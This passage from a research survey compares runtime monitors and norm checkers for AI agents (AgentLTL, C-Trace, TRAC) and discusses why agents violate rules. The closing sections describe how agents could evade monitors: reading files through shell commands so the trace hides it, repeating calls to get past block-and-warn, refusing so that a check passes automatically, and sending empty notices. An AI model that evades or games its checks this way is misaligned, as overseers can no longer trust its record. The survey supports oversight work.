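After step 3 of run B, the agent has read the file but hasn't yet sent the notice. An overseer would want to know that the agent broke the ban on reading without a ticket at step 2, that it hasn't made up for it, and that it owes the customer a notice by step 4. She can then remind the agent, send the notice herself or wait one more step. Once the notice has gone out, she can close the case but still count it as a violation.

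A single score can't show how the violations in two runs differ. Suppose *Ticket*, *Notice* and *Log* have equal weight in a score like AgentLTL's. Runs C and D would both score one third, although in run C the customer never learned of the reading and in run D the log entry is missing. AgentLTL and C-Trace both list the individual rules that a run broke, but they are much weaker at handling duties that arise from a violation.

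| System | Can it express a duty that arises from a violation? | Does it show what the agent still owes? |
|---|---|---|
| C-Trace | not with its four rules | no |
| AgentLTL | yes, but none of its six layers contains one | no |
| MAC-Bench | it only flags violations | no |
| TRAC | yes, as an LTL formula | yes |

C-Trace does not let a later event make an earlier violation compliant, so it applies strong compliance throughout. It leaves out the duty to report data breaches, the closest counterpart in data protection law to the notice in Norm 1. Its reference version uses a temporal logic with deadlines, so adding such a duty would not require changing the approach.

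AgentLTL has the operators needed for *Repair*, but its built-in predicate for "the agent called this tool", taken literally, is true if the call occurs anywhere in the run. A notice sent before the reading would then count as a response to it. To avoid this, whoever writes the norm has to write a custom predicate that checks only the current step.

TRAC comes closest to what the overseer needs. If it monitored *Ticket* and *Repair* side by side, it would report that *Ticket* was violated at step 2 and give the steps that led to this verdict as evidence. The part of *Repair* still to be satisfied would be the agent's duty to send a notice at one of the next two steps or suspend itself at the third. As with any pair of LTL formulas, the overseer would still have to know which one describes the remedy.

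Alamdari and colleagues already put the remaining formula to use. An extended version of TRAC estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps by sampling what the agent might do. If the risk is too high, it has three possible responses:

- It adds the remaining formula to the agent's prompt in plain words.
- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
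- It hands the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the norms.

For every combination of model and simulated world, at least one of these prompts reduced violations, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. The experiments used the prompts to prevent violations, but the same method could remind an agent of a compensating duty after a violation, which would be easy to test.

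### Why the agent broke the rule

Two agents may leave the same trace for different reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit, either to arrive sooner or because the passenger is having a medical emergency. They argue that detecting violations isn't enough, and propose an architecture with three stages.

In the first stage, a monitor works out which norms apply and which of them the agent broke, much as Governatori's checker does. The second stage sorts the violation into one of five types:

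- an unintentional violation, for which the agent has a valid excuse;
- a justified exception, such as the emergency;
- civil disobedience, where the agent breaks a rule openly, accepts the sanction and argues that the rule should change;
- trolling, where the agent breaks a rule openly, gives no reason and wants the sanction;
- direct disobedience, which covers everything else.

In the third stage, the institution chooses its response. It waives or reduces the sanction for a justified exception and often treats an unintentional violation mildly. It sanctions the other three types, but only civil disobedience also leads it to review the rule.

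This design separates the norms from the policy for enforcing them. When the taxi has a good reason to speed, its status becomes "breached, waived" rather than "compliant", so the record still shows the violation. This is also the best argument for distinguishing weak compliance from strong. A waiver depends on why the agent broke the rule, whereas compensation depends on what the agent did afterwards. In run B, the agent offers no reason, so the architecture would classify the reading as direct disobedience whether or not a notice followed. The architecture would need another status for violations that the agent has compensated for.

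The design has other weak points if the agent is a language model. Direct disobedience is meant to be intentional, but it is also the default category, so an agent that broke a rule by mistake and offered no excuse would be classified the same way as one that broke it deliberately and hoped to go unnoticed. A justification passes the minimum test if it is relevant, fits the agent's own account of events and isn't contradicted by reliable evidence. Language models are good at writing such justifications, so an overseer should probably demand positive evidence, such as a record of the emergency call. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested their concept. They decided that a toy implementation would teach them little more than analysis did.

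If the designers can foresee a good reason, they can write it into the rules. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn ethical concerns into a program that enforces them. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers first agree on rules. Engineers then translate the rules into a formal model that a computer can analyse and execute. The program they build around the autonomous system runs this model and steers the system's behaviour. People can add or remove rules while the system is in use.

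Their example is a firefighting drone:

- When the camera starts, sound the alarm,
- unless a person is nearby, in which case fly home,
- unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case there is no duty.

The alternative duty to fly home comes from an exception, a person standing near the drone, rather than from a violation. Stating Norm 1 in this form would require a separate rule, "when the agent has read a file without a ticket, notify the customer". The reading would trigger this rule, but the program would not represent the notice as making up for a violation.

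The example also shows why the formal model is useful. In the description by De Sanctis and colleagues, the last condition that holds takes priority, which suggests that the drone has no duty when it is hot and nobody is nearby. Their code, however, checks for a person first and, finding none, sounds the alarm. A team with only the English rule might not notice this difference before a fire occurred.

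### What a checker can't see

A monitor applies only the norms that somebody has written down. AgentLTL's six layers don't cover privacy, timing or coordination between agents, and an agent that followed a harmful procedure exactly would get a perfect score. Alamdari and colleagues worry that companies may trust their monitors too much and so deploy unsafe systems. A language model that reads the whole log may detect something alarming that no rule covers, which is a good reason to run one alongside the monitor despite the language model's error rate.

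Some norms can't be checked from a single trace. Elkoussy and Perez mention the requirement that parallel tool calls not interfere with each other. Checking this requires knowing what would have happened without the other call, and a record of one run doesn't contain that.

The log may be incomplete, since an interceptor records only what passes through it. If the customer-service agent can also run shell commands, it could open the file that way, and the trace would contain a line of code instead of the "read file" action named in the norm. The labeller would have to recognise what the command does. If the agent ran a script written by somebody else, the command might not show that the file was opened, and the right verdict would then be "unknown".

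Agents can also satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. When Elkoussy and Perez told their models to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse, more answers passed the formal check. For the two larger models, most of the gain came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no names to verify. An agent could similarly get any call past block-and-warn by making it twice. The models rarely did so, but an agent trained under this kind of enforcement might learn to.

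An agent could just as easily meet the wording of Norm 1 without informing the customer. A call to "notify" with the right customer number and the message "We value your privacy" would count as a notice. The company could require a label confirming that the message tells the customer what happened, but it would then depend on a language model to apply that label correctly.
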